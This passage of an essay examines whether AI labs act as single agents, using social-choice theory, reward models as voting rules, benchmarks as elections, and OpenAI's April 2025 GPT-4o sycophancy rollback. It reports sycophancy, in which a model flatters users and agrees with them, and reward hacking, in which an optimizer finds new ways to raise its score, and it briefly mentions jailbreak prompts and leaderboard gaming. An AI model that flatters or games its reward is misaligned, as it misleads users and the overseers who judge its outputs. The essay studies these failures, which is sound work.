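Every row is consistent, and every row overrules a majority on a different question. The order also affects what the lab does next. In the second row the staff would probably train the model to refuse more reliably, while in the third they would replace the test. Whoever sets the order therefore has a good deal of power, and if nobody sets it, it depends on when each question comes up. List and Pettit see no independent way to tell which propositions should come first. Someone who is sure that release would be wrong may reasonably conclude that one of the conditions must be false, even if she can't yet say which.

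Pettit suggests what he calls a straw vote, a provisional vote with feedback. The group votes on each question as it arises and checks the result against its earlier decisions. If the result fits, the group adopts it for now. Otherwise, the group identifies the smallest set of conflicting votes and discusses which to give up. On the release board, Carla might show Ana the leaked questions. If Ana then changes her vote on validity, the board resolves the contradiction without overruling anyone.

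This version is the most responsive to members, but it takes time and can fail. If no member will change their vote, the board still has to overrule a majority on some question or leave the conflict unresolved, and Pettit accepts that a group which can't resolve such conflicts may have to dissolve. In variants he describes, a separate committee could look for inconsistencies and send them back, or work out all the consistent combinations and let the members choose one. The release case has four combinations, since each of the two conditions can be true or false and together they determine the release decision. A program could instantly list them for the board to choose from.

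Pettit holds that a group gets a mind of its own from having to choose which majority to overrule. This fairly describes a board that reaches a settlement by arguing, but it fits a lab much less well if a program simply applies a fixed order and files the result.

List and Pettit describe several other ways out of the dilemma. One is for members to talk until their views converge enough. In a group with an odd number of members, it is enough that they could be lined up in one order so that, for every proposition, all the supporters are at one end and all the opponents at the other. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose views are consistent. Reviewers who differ only in how strict they are would line up like this, but reviewers who differ because one knows about statistics and another about training data may not. A lab with varied experts is therefore more exposed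 to the dilemma than one whose reviewers all think alike.

The board could also give one person authority to settle conflicts, perhaps with a right of appeal, but this would give up anonymity. Or it could accept only what a very large majority supports. For three connected questions, that majority has to exceed two thirds, so all members of a three-person board would have to agree. Ana, Ben and Carla would then accept nothing. This does little harm if the model is still in the lab, because it stays there, but a model already in use would keep running.

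### Reward models as a form of voting

The people who compare answers for a reward model are voting too, though they may never think of it that way. The lab has thousands of their choices, many of them in conflict, and has to turn them into one score for each answer. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every answer has a score, u, and that the chance of a person preferring answer a to answer b is:

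P(a preferred to b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

Two answers with the same score each win half the time. An answer one point ahead wins 73% of the time, and one two points ahead wins 88%. During training, the optimizer adjusts the reward model to reduce a penalty. For each comparison, the penalty is log(1 + e^−d), where d is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen answer leads by one point and 1.31 if it trails by one.

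*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if the formula describes people's choices correctly, one answer beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote, and training on the scores leads to that answer. But the formula treats disagreement as noise around a shared opinion. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that annotators may instead want different things, in which case the reward model combines their preferences as an election does.

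In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that reward model training combines differences in "hidden context" by a voting rule called Borda count. Hidden context is anything that affects a person's choice but isn't among the reward model's inputs, such as who the person is. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating another answer, and the reward model ranks answers by this count.

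The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between pairs drawn at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. When the penalty is at its lowest, no small change to any score can reduce it, so the average win rate that the scores predict for each answer equals its average win rate in the data. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so of two answers, the one that wins more often must have the higher score.

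Suppose that 60% of annotators rank three answers in the order x, y, z, and the other 40% rank them y, z, x. The table gives the share of annotators who prefer each answer to each of the others.

| Answer | Against x | Against y | Against z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| y | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| z | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

Answer y wins, although 60% of the annotators prefer x to y and rank x first of the three. The scores that best fit these votes are about 0 for x, 0.30 for y and −1.24 for z. Under these scores, 58% of people would prefer y to x, but only 40% do. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example of the same pattern, with five people choosing colours.

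This outcome is arguably acceptable, since nobody ranks y last, whereas 40% rank x last. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda count favours answers acceptable to many people over answers with narrower, stronger support, and they mention the standard complaint that it therefore rewards blandness. The effect of z is harder to defend. Without z, x would have won by 60 to 40. If the model generating the answers also produces a paraphrase of z, y's average win rate rises from 70% to 80%, while x's stays at 60%. Language models often produce such near-copies.

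Later training can turn a small lead in score into a large lead in probability. In the idealised case, the final model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to its original probability times e^βu, where u is the answer's score and β sets how hard the lab pushes towards high scores. If the model was originally equally likely to answer x or y, it becomes about 1.4 times as likely to answer y as x when β is 1, and about 21 times as likely when β is 10.

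A seemingly technical choice can reverse the result and so decide whose preference prevails. Many labs first reduce the votes on each pair to a single majority label, treating the minority as noise. Halpern and colleagues note that this replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win. Answer x then wins two contests, y wins one and z none, so x ranks first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) claims more generally that every objective for learning from preferences contains some rule for collective decisions.

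In practice a reward model has to generalise from features of the text, so it can't give every answer the score that fits best, and this can make matters worse. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a construction by Ge and colleagues in which scores are a linear function of a few features, and the best-fitting reward model ranks one answer above another even though everybody prefers the second. More recently, according to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy have shown that suitably reweighting the penalty can enforce agreement with unanimous and majority preferences. A lab still has to know it has the problem before it looks for such a remedy.

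A reward model can't be inconsistent in quite the way the release board was, because it ranks answers by numerical score. If x scores above y and y above z, then x scores above z. Majority preferences, however, can form a cycle. If a third of the annotators rank the answers x, y, z, a third y, z, x and a third z, x, y, then one majority prefers x to y, another y to z, and another z to x. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites a result that, under general preferences, the chance of such a cycle approaches one as the number of annotators grows. Scoring removes the cycle, but the ranking of x and y then no longer depends only on what people think of x and y, a drawback much like the one List and Pettit describe.

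### Benchmarks as elections

Labs face the same difficulty when they compare models on many tests at once. Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt treat a benchmark with several tasks as an election in which the tasks are the voters and the models are the candidates. They apply the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which is related to List and Pettit's but concerns rankings, to benchmarks that combine a ranking from each task. They also find a trade-off in existing benchmarks: the more the tasks' rankings differ, the more easily an irrelevant change alters the overall ranking.

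The earlier example shows how removing a losing checkpoint can change which one a team keeps. Let x, y and z be three checkpoints, and suppose x comes first, y second and z last on six of ten tasks, while the order on the other four is y, z, x. A team that ranks the checkpoints by Borda count will keep y. If someone deletes z to save disk space before the comparison, the same team with the same rule will keep x.

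People can exploit this sensitivity. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) studies public leaderboards, which rank models by people's votes on pairs of answers, and considers strategic nomination, in which a developer enters extra models to help a particular one. Under the standard Borda count, strategic nomination could raise a model by up to 15 places. A version that gives the model in rank r a weight of 1/r reduced the largest gain to 8 places.

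One alternative is to stop producing a single ranking. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) proposes a way to find the Pareto frontier, the set of models for which no rival is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. This gives up completeness, since two models on the frontier may not be ranked against each other. A lab that can release only one model next will still have to choose between them, and the frontier gives it no reason to prefer either.

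*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) provides some evidence that the choice of voting rule matters less than all this suggests. It applied three methods, including Bradley–Terry and Borda count, to the same sets of comparisons among 50 items. All three were almost equally accurate at every level of comparison quality, which affected accuracy far more than the choice of method did. But accuracy only makes sense if there is a correct order. If Ben and Carla disagree because one of them has made a mistake, better evidence may be all the lab needs. In the example, though, neither the 60% nor the 40% has made a mistake, so the voting rule decides which group wins.

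### Who or what notices a conflict and repairs it

Even an agent sometimes contradicts itself, so the question to ask about a contradictory vote is who or what notices the conflict and corrects it.

| Conflict | What can register it | What can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model's predictions differ from people's choices | The training software, which computes the penalty | The optimizer |
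| Rewards rise while the answers get worse | People who read the answers | Staff who collect new comparisons or change the score |
| Most people prefer x, and the reward model favours y | Anyone who checks the scores against the votes on that pair | Staff who choose another voting rule |
| The board accepts both conditions and refuses release | Anyone who puts the decisions side by side | The board, or someone with authority over it |

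The optimizer corrects only one kind of mismatch in this table, the error measured by its score, though it does so far more often and more precisely than any person could. If the score itself is wrong, optimizing it makes the problem worse, as with the padded answers, and only staff can step in, as they did when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025. In the 60–40 example, the gradient is zero once the scores reach 0, 0.30 and −1.24, so the optimizer stops adjusting them even though the prediction for x and y is still wrong by about 18 percentage points.

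Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method which receives only comparisons can always work out which answer does people the most good on average, so collecting more comparisons wouldn't help. They imagine a company whose chatbot advises students on applying to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from poor families. Most customers are well off and would rather read something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. The majority gains slightly, and the poorer students may not find out how to pay for college. The comparisons record which answer each student preferred but not how much it mattered, so somebody would have to ask the students that as well.

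Software can at least help people notice hidden disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues built a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign of disagreement. They tested the model on a dataset in which annotators had judged half of the comparisons for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness, but the data given to the model did not label which criterion applied. In one version of the method, the visible text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores with the helpfulness data alone, 77% with the harmlessness data alone and 53% with the two combined, so the method had detected the conflict.

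Siththaranjan and colleagues also tried jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. Another version of the new method, which judged each answer by the low end of its range of scores, did so for 13%. Its accuracy at recognising helpful answers was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model. But people had decided that caution was the right response to disagreement, while the method only marks where the disagreement is. The researchers advise designers to examine those answers before anyone deploys the model.

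A repair supports different candidate systems depending on where in the system it happens. If Ana notices the board's contradiction and the board resolves it, that is evidence that the board is unified, and adding the optimizer to the candidate system contributes nothing. If a program flags the conflict and the staff resolve it, the mixed system has resolved a conflict that the staff alone might have missed. An AI research agent that compared every launch plan with every evaluation report could catch contradictions that no human has time to look for. If the staff came to rely on it for that, it would be part of the system in the sense used earlier, and the case for a single agent made of people and machines would be somewhat stronger.

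Fully automatic repair is limited evidence of unity. A program that deduces the release decision from the two conditions will keep the lab's records consistent even when every reviewer opposes the release. Bennett's complaint about the thermostat applies here, since one mechanism explains every instance. The lab provides better evidence of unity if it can respond to a contradiction in several ways and chooses according to the cause. For example, it might write new test questions when Carla is right about the leak and run a longer test when Ben is right about the sample.

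It also matters which judgements the lab drops to restore consistency. It can drop whichever one would block a launch. It might declare Carla's leak trivial this time, lower the bar to 75% the next time, and find a reason to discount the sample size after that. Each repair could look reasonable to someone who saw only that case, and the records would contain no contradictions. An investigator who compared ten such repairs might find that the lab is highly unified, but that its goal is to meet a launch date rather than its published release criteria.

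## Comparing a one-agent model with a many-agent model

An investigator who suspects that a lab is aiming at a launch date can ask what the lab would do if the date no longer mattered. Suppose the lab has promised the model to a large customer for April, and the customer goes bankrupt in February. If the lab was hurrying for that customer, it should now have time to deal with Carla's leaked questions. If it keeps finding reasons to discount every bad result, it may have some other single goal, or several people there may have separate reasons to hurry.

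A one-agent model and a many-agent model of the lab often lead to the same predictions on an ordinary day. Their predictions are more likely to differ when circumstances change.

### The adaptation test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would change their policy, the rule that determines what they do in each situation, if their actions affected the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit counts as an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe does not, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

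The simplest example in "Discovering Agents" is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The cheese is on the right square 90% of the time. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose only 75% of the time. The mouse chooses right. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, it will choose left. It will also choose left if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice usually carries the mouse the opposite way from its choice.

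A further experiment separates the mouse's goal from its means by letting the mouse get the cheese equally often wherever it ends up. The mouse then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, which mattered only because they affected its chance of getting the cheese. Similarly, one could ask whether a lab would still tune its models to a benchmark if customers stopped reading the scores.

A thermostat fails the adaptation test. If someone replaces the heater with a unit that cools the room, the thermostat still switches the unit on whenever the room is cold, which makes the room colder. But if the thermostat's designers had known about the new unit, they would have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat together with its designers passes the test.

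Kenton and colleagues apply the same analysis to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Imagine a program that has learned to leave a maze by the north exit, where the reward is. If we freeze its parameters and move the reward to the south exit, it still goes north. If we train it again, it learns to go south. The training process is therefore an agent by this test, but a frozen program generally isn't. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

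This test is easier for training to pass than Pettit's standard, by which the optimizer looked like a sunflower. But training adapts only to changes that affect the score. If people's tastes change and nobody collects new comparisons, training continues as before. Only a system that includes the staff can adapt to that, so the test's result depends on which consequences we vary.

Frozen language models may also adapt to changes better than other frozen policies. Kenton and colleagues note that it is easy to tell a human about a change. One can also tell a research agent. If the agent reads in its instructions that long experiments now cost ten times as much, it will probably plan shorter ones without retraining.

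The test can reveal influence that the designers thought they had ruled out. Some researchers worried that a system recommending articles or videos might push people towards extreme views, because people with extreme views are easier to predict. They proposed rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers usually build such a model from past clicks. If people reacted differently to what they were shown, the model would change, and so would the recommendations. The system would still be adapting to how it influences people. A lab that trains on ratings from its own users should check for this effect.

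Evidence that a system adapts doesn't tell us how many agents it contains. Kenton and colleagues turn their test into an algorithm that sorts decisions among agents according to the goals they serve. They describe a case it gets wrong, in which a robot helps a human and has to infer her preferences from what she does. Because the two share one goal, the algorithm assigns all their decisions to a single agent. It would also count any lab whose staff sincerely wanted the same thing as one agent, even if they worked together badly.

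### When one agent is a faithful summary of several

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, address the question of number directly. For them, a group is a collective agent if we can successfully predict its behaviour by treating its joint actions as rational and directed at a goal. This is the intentional stance applied to groups, with a strict standard for success. Their method has four steps:

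1. Build a detailed model that contains every agent, what each is trying to achieve, and how each affects the others.
2. Build a simpler model in which one agent replaces several.
3. Write a dictionary that translates outcomes and changes in the detailed model into the terms of the simple one.
4. Make a change in the detailed model, let everyone respond, and translate the outcome. Then translate the change first and let the single agent respond. The results have to match.

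In symbols, with M for the detailed model and M* for the simple one, the requirement is:

translation of (what M does after a change) = what M* does after (translation of the change)

The simple model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one if this holds for every change the dictionary covers, including no change at all. The abstraction is "strong" if every possible setting of the simple model corresponds to something one could do in the detailed model.

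The requirement about changes makes the standard strict. If a lab has released a model every April for five years, the claim that it wants to release in April fits the record, but so does the claim that it is following a fixed annual schedule.

### The actor and the critic

Actor-critic, a common design in reinforcement learning, is the best worked-out example. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor takes the action with the highest prediction. The critic's penalty is the squared difference between predicted and actual reward, so its score depends only on accuracy. The actor's score is the critic's prediction, so neither part maximises the reward itself.

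Suppose there are two buttons and a lamp. The left button turns the lamp on 20% of the time and the right button 70% of the time. A reward follows 90% of the time if the lamp is on and 10% of the time if it is off. An accurate critic predicts:

left: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

right: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

The actor presses the right button. If we reverse the rewards, so that a dark lamp brings a reward 90% of the time, the predictions become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor presses the left one. A single agent that knew the odds and wanted the reward would make the same two choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the odds are, so the one-agent model is a strong abstraction of the pair. Kenton and colleagues had already called the one-agent model an accurate, less detailed description, but they did not argue for it.

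Someone who checks each part's incentives separately, with the standard method for single agents, will find that neither has an incentive to control the lamp, even though the pair presses whichever button puts the lamp in the rewarded state. A safety reviewer who inspected a lab one team at a time could similarly miss an incentive that the teams have together.

The proof covers a single decision, with a critic that predicts perfectly. The one-agent model leaves out the critic, so it can't represent changes to it. If we freeze the critic's predictions at 0.26 and 0.66 and then reverse the rewards, the actor keeps pressing the right-hand button, while the one-agent model wrongly predicts that it will switch. Much the same happens when a lab keeps using an old reward model after people's preferences have changed.

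### Why a shared goal is not enough

Sharing a goal is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for two parts to act as one agent. Suppose two teams each choose between an old and a new data format. The result is worth 1 to each team if both use the old format, 2 if both use the new one, and 0 if they differ. A single agent choosing for both would pick the new format. But if each team makes the best choice given what the other is doing, both may stay with the old format indefinitely, because switching alone would reduce the result from 1 to 0.

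Jørgensen and colleagues use a game with these payoffs to show that the one-agent model can fail even when everyone wants the same thing. The model works again if each side assumes, when choosing, that the other will adjust. In a lab, a weekly meeting at which both teams can agree to switch would probably be enough to make it work.

### Countries as agents

Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total to test how well the idea works when the match is only approximate. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point and are harmed by the world total. The researchers made pollution less attractive to particular citizens, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with preferences of the same general form as a citizen's. They trained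 a neural network on 1,000 such changes to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries', then tested it on 500 new ones.

The baseline is a forecast that pollution stays where it was before the change. The errors are averages, summed over the five countries.

| How the country decides | Error of the one-agent model | Error of the baseline | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
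| It maximises its citizens' total welfare, with payments that make honest voting worthwhile | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| It takes the median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| It obeys one citizen picked at random | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

In the first row, the one-agent model is exact because adding up citizens' preferences of this form gives a total of the same form, so the remaining error comes from estimation. The median rule is better evidence for the one-agent model because the model wasn't guaranteed to work there.

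A country ruled by a randomly drawn dictator is easy to predict once we know who the dictator is, because it pursues her preferences. The one-agent model still fails, because the next draw brings a different dictator with a different goal. A lab would have the same problem if whichever vice-president was on duty decided about releases, although each decision might look purposeful.

Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept. Its citizens respond perfectly to one another, and the method assumes that a campaign changes only one part of a country's preferences. The researchers know this assumption to be true only for the first voting rule.

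### Ruling out an agent

One of their theorems, Proposition 16, works in the other direction and gives conditions under which no agent of the interesting kind can appear at the higher level. It assumes that the simple model is a strong abstraction of the detailed one. Take a decision in the simple model that stands for some group of parts in the detailed model, and assume two more things:

- The dictionary never merges different inputs. If two settings of the information behind the decision differ in the detailed model, they still differ in the simple one.
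- Each of the parts has an independent mechanism, which means that it follows one fixed policy whatever happens to the policies and causal rules elsewhere.

Then whatever makes the decision is not a non-trivial agent, meaning an agent whose policy differs between at least two sets of circumstances.

Because the abstraction is strong, each set of circumstances in the simple model results from some change to the detailed model. The parts keep their policies under all these changes, so they respond to the same inputs in the same way. The dictionary merges no inputs, so this remains true after translation, and the policy in the simple model is therefore the same in every set of circumstances.

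The assumption about inputs is easy to overlook. Suppose a clerk always approves red forms and rejects blue ones. If our simple model records only that a form arrived, the clerk will seem to have become stricter when the share of blue forms rises.

For a lab, the theorem suggests that connecting only frozen models, fixed thresholds and unchanging scripts in a chain doesn't by itself create an adaptive agent. The program that labels a checkpoint "restricted" at 160 correct answers belongs in this class. If the candidate system also includes people who revise the threshold when it stops working, the second assumption fails, so the theorem no longer applies and can't show that those people and the program form an agent.

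### A lab with two possible models

A small example brings these ideas together. Suppose a lab's training can produce either of two policies. F flatters people, and has a helpfulness of 3 and a truth of 0. H is honest, with a helpfulness of 2 and a truth of 2. The staff value the sum, so F is worth 3 to them and H is worth 4. The optimizer maximises a different quantity:

score = helpfulness + w × truth

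F always scores 3 because its truth is 0. H scores 2 + 2w, so the optimizer produces H if w is above 0.5 and F if w is below 0.5. The lab can set w in three ways.

The staff adjust w by trying a value, looking at the resulting model, and changing w if they would have preferred the other model. Suppose they settle on w = 3 and get H.

**w is fixed at 0.** Someone left truth out of the score years ago and nobody can now change it. The optimizer produces F.

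A script sets w to 0 or 3 at random before each run, so half the runs produce F and half produce H.

Suppose H's truth drops to 0.5, perhaps because a new subject has come up on which it is often wrong. H is then worth only 2.5 to the staff, so they prefer F. With w still at 3, the optimizer gives H a score of 3.5 and keeps producing it. Staff who can adjust w notice this and lower w, and any value below 2 makes the optimizer produce F. If w is fixed at 0, the lab still gets F. If the coin sets w, the lab still gets each policy half the time, because H wins whenever w is 3.

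| How the lab sets w | H's truth is 2 | H's truth is 0.5 | Goal that predicts both results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff adjust it | H | F | Helpfulness plus truth |
| Fixed at 0 | F | F | Helpfulness alone |
| Coin picks 0 or 3 | F or H, half each | F or H, half each | None that stays the same between runs |

In the first lab, a one-agent model with the goal "helpfulness plus truth" predicts both results correctly without using w. A many-agent model does too, but it needs the current w, the point at which the optimizer switches, and how the staff react to what they see. List's first premise requires this kind of advantage.

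The prediction's success doesn't show that the optimizer is a member of the group, or even a part of it, because the prediction would be equally good for one engineer working alone with an optimizer as her tool. Comparing the models tests whether staff and software together pursue one goal, but it doesn't determine what role each plays in the system.

The second lab also acts as one agent, though that agent is better described as the training process without the staff, because the staff's values don't affect any of the results. Its goal may be one that none of the staff hold. The first two results aren't enough to show that there is an agent, since a rock marked "F" would match them, so we also cut F's helpfulness to 1. The optimizer then switches to H, as an agent pursuing helpfulness would.

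In the third lab, anyone who sees the coin before the run can predict the result, just as anyone who knows who the dictator is can predict what the country will do. Without seeing the coin, no one can use a single goal to predict which policy the lab will produce in the first two situations. But if F's helpfulness falls to 1, the lab always produces H, because H is then better on both measures. A one-agent model can therefore be right about some changes and useless for others, which is a reason to measure how well it predicts.

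### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure called maximum-entropy goal-directedness. It compares two ways of predicting what a system will do. One is guessing at random. The other assumes that the system is pursuing a certain goal, with some level of skill, and is otherwise as random as possible. The measure uses whichever level of skill fits the behaviour best:

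goal-directedness = average log probability of the actions, assuming the goal − log(1 / number of options)

A mouse that moves towards visible cheese 80% of the time scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. One that always moves towards it scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0.

To apply this to the three labs, suppose each trains many models, and H's truth is 2 for half of them and 0.5 for the other half.

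| How the lab sets w | Towards helpfulness plus truth | Towards helpfulness alone |
|---|---|---|
| Staff adjust it | 0.69 | 0 |
| Fixed at 0 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| Coin picks 0 or 3 | 0 | 0 |

A lab that always produces F oddly scores 0.05, even though it does slightly worse on the sum than random choice would, because the measure counts reliable failure as well as reliable success. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a minus sign for such cases.

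The measure also depends on how hard the goal is to achieve. In one experiment, a simulated agent had to cross a grid without going over a cliff, and the researchers gradually enlarged the area that counted as the goal. The best policy's score for that goal decreased as the area grew, because more policies would have done well. Similarly, if nearly any model would pass a lab's release criteria, the lab's perfect record of meeting them is weak evidence that it is aiming to meet them.

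One theorem about this measure shows why it may not identify a lab's ultimate goal. If a system affects a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, it will appear at least as directed towards the intermediate outcome as towards the distant one. For example, if a lab's training choices affect its revenue only through a benchmark score, the lab will appear at least as directed towards the benchmark score as towards revenue.

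Computing the measure also requires running different policies in the system's environment, so records of past behaviour alone aren't enough. The score describes behaviour only in familiar conditions, and two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early choice takes them into different situations.

### Measuring how integrated a group is

A group could score well on goal-directedness because one member does all the work. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) instead tests whether a group of language models is integrated or merely a collection.

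In the main experiments, ten copies of a model play a guessing game. Each proposes a whole number, and the ten numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The players can't communicate, don't know how many others there are, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all reason alike, they get stuck. With a target of 53, the total is 50 if all ten say 5 and 60 if all ten say 6, so they can succeed only if some players change their numbers while others keep theirs.

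Riedl looks for synergy, meaning information that several things carry jointly but not separately. A stairwell lamp with a switch on each floor is a simple case. The position of one switch tells you nothing about whether the lamp is on, but the two positions together settle it. One of his tests asks how well the group's current error predicts its next error, and subtracts what each player's guess predicts alone:

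synergy score = information in the group's error − sum of the information in each player's guess

A positive score means the whole carries predictive information beyond what its members carry individually. The score can miss synergy if the members duplicate one another, so Riedl also tests pairs and groups of three. To rule out coincidence, he repeats the calculations on shuffled data. One shuffle mixes up which player made which guess, and another shifts the players' guesses in time relative to one another.

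He randomly varied the instructions. Groups with plain instructions showed strong synergy over time but little coordination between players. When he gave each player a persona, with a name, occupation and personality, the players developed stable differences. When he also told them to think about what the others might do, their differences complemented each other in ways that served the goal.

This is good evidence that the same software can form a loose collection or an integrated group, depending on a few lines of text. An investigator therefore can't infer how integrated a lab's research agents are from the model they run on. The study doesn't claim that the groups outperform a single player, or that the measures show who influences whom.

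Riedl's method is attractive for labs because it works on records of behaviour. But it needs many rounds of a similar task, and information measures of this kind tend to show patterns that aren't there when data are scarce. A lab's research agents may produce enough rounds in an afternoon, while its release board, which makes perhaps six decisions a year, would take decades.

### Goals that fit anything

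Any system counts as an agent if we are free to choose its goal. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. We could say its goal is to keep the room at 20 degrees. Similarly, we could say a rock's goal is to convince everyone that it is a rock. In reinforcement learning, the standard example is a reward of zero for everything, which is consistent with any behaviour because it makes every action equally good.

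Jørgensen and colleagues observe that such a goal produces no false predictions, but no informative ones either. Requiring the policy to change in at least two circumstances rules out the rock. A subtler version of the problem is a goal about the system's own actions. MacDermott and colleagues note that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards doing exactly what it does, so measuring how directed a language model is towards the text it produces would be pointless. "The lab wants to follow its board's decisions" has the same fault if we are trying to predict those decisions. An investigator should name the goal before seeing the results, and the goal should concern something outside the system, such as revenue or the number of harmful answers.

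### Experimenting on a working lab

Kenton and colleagues' algorithm for the adaptation test is guaranteed to find the right agents only if the experimenter can make each variable depend on its causes in any way she likes, and the agents know about the change and respond optimally. Nobody can run such an experiment on a lab. For example, a regulator can't remove a lab's competitors for a year to see whether it would test its models for longer.

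Smaller experiments are possible. Staff can change w in cheap trial runs. With the directors' consent, an auditor could give the release board a report with altered test results and see whether its decision changes. This works only if the board doesn't recognise the drill. Outside events such as a new law or the customer's bankruptcy also help, but they rarely change only one thing. The bankruptcy, for example, removes both the deadline and some of the money for testing.

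Another difficulty is that the models of Jørgensen and colleagues describe a state in which everyone has finished adjusting to everyone else, and a lab may never reach one. For example, the staff might add a penalty for long answers, the optimizer might find another way to get high scores from the reward model, and the staff might then change the scoring again. The researchers say that their present models don't capture ongoing learning or strategies that cycle.

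### The choice of frame

Even with unlimited experiments, the answer would depend on how we describe the system. Abel and colleagues argue that this is true of agency in general. They start from an account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that we can judge whether a system meets each condition only relative to a prior choice, and they call the set of choices a reference frame.

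Whether the lab with the coin counts as a consistent agent depends on where we draw the system's boundary, even though the lab itself is the same in each case. If we put the coin outside the system, w is a circumstance that the system responds to, and the system is a consistent agent that always maximises helpfulness plus w times truth. If we put the coin inside, the system has no steady goal.

Whether a system adapts also depends on how we describe it. If a frozen research agent reads about a price rise and plans cheaper experiments, we could say that it changed its behaviour or that it applied the same fixed rule to a new input. Kenton and colleagues add that a system's apparent goals depend on which variables we include in our model. If a lab cares about release criteria only because they protect its revenue, and our model leaves revenue out, the criteria will look like the lab's final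 goal.

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong. They show that several frames are often available, but that doesn't make them equally good. They mention predictive power as a possible way to choose, but leave it to later work. They also say that their argument is informal and has no proof yet. Even a claim made relative to a frame can be wrong, as when someone misstates a train's speed relative to the platform.

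We should choose the system's boundary based on what we want to know, before we look at the results. An investigator who tries a dozen boundaries until one gives a system that fits the description of an agent has learned very little. An engineer who wants to know how raising w will change the next model can leave the staff outside the system, but a regulator who wants to know whether a fine would change what the lab releases has to include them.

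## Applying the tests to three recorded decisions

OpenAI and Anthropic have made three decisions that are well enough documented to try the tests on. In each case, the candidate system is the whole company, staff and training pipeline together.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then the model behind ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and OpenAI revised it every few months. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff try many small training changes separately, combine the ones that seem to help, and evaluate the result. For reinforcement learning, they combine several reward signals and decide how much each one counts.

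The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to answers. It also changed how the model used memory and brought in newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people and agree with whatever they think.

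Before the launch, staff had three kinds of evidence about how the new model behaved. Automated tests looked good. Users also seemed to like the model in an A/B test, where a small share of users get the new version and staff compare their reactions with other people's. But some of the expert testers, who talk to each model before its release, said that it "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, these testers were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users.

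OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back a model with good results because of a few people's impressions. It released the model, and cites the positive signals from trial users as its reason.

OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on the chatbot. Yet none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, so the company was like Pettit's robot without a receptor that could detect bottles.

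The new version began reaching users on Thursday 24 April and reached all of them by Friday. Staff watched the feedback over the weekend and by Sunday could see the model wasn't behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

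Staff had to make this correction because the optimizer was raising a score that included users' approval. They made it quickly, so information evidently flowed well once the model was in public use, though it had flowed less well before then. The testers' doubts reached whoever made the decision, but nobody had built what the researchers knew about sycophancy into the launch tests.

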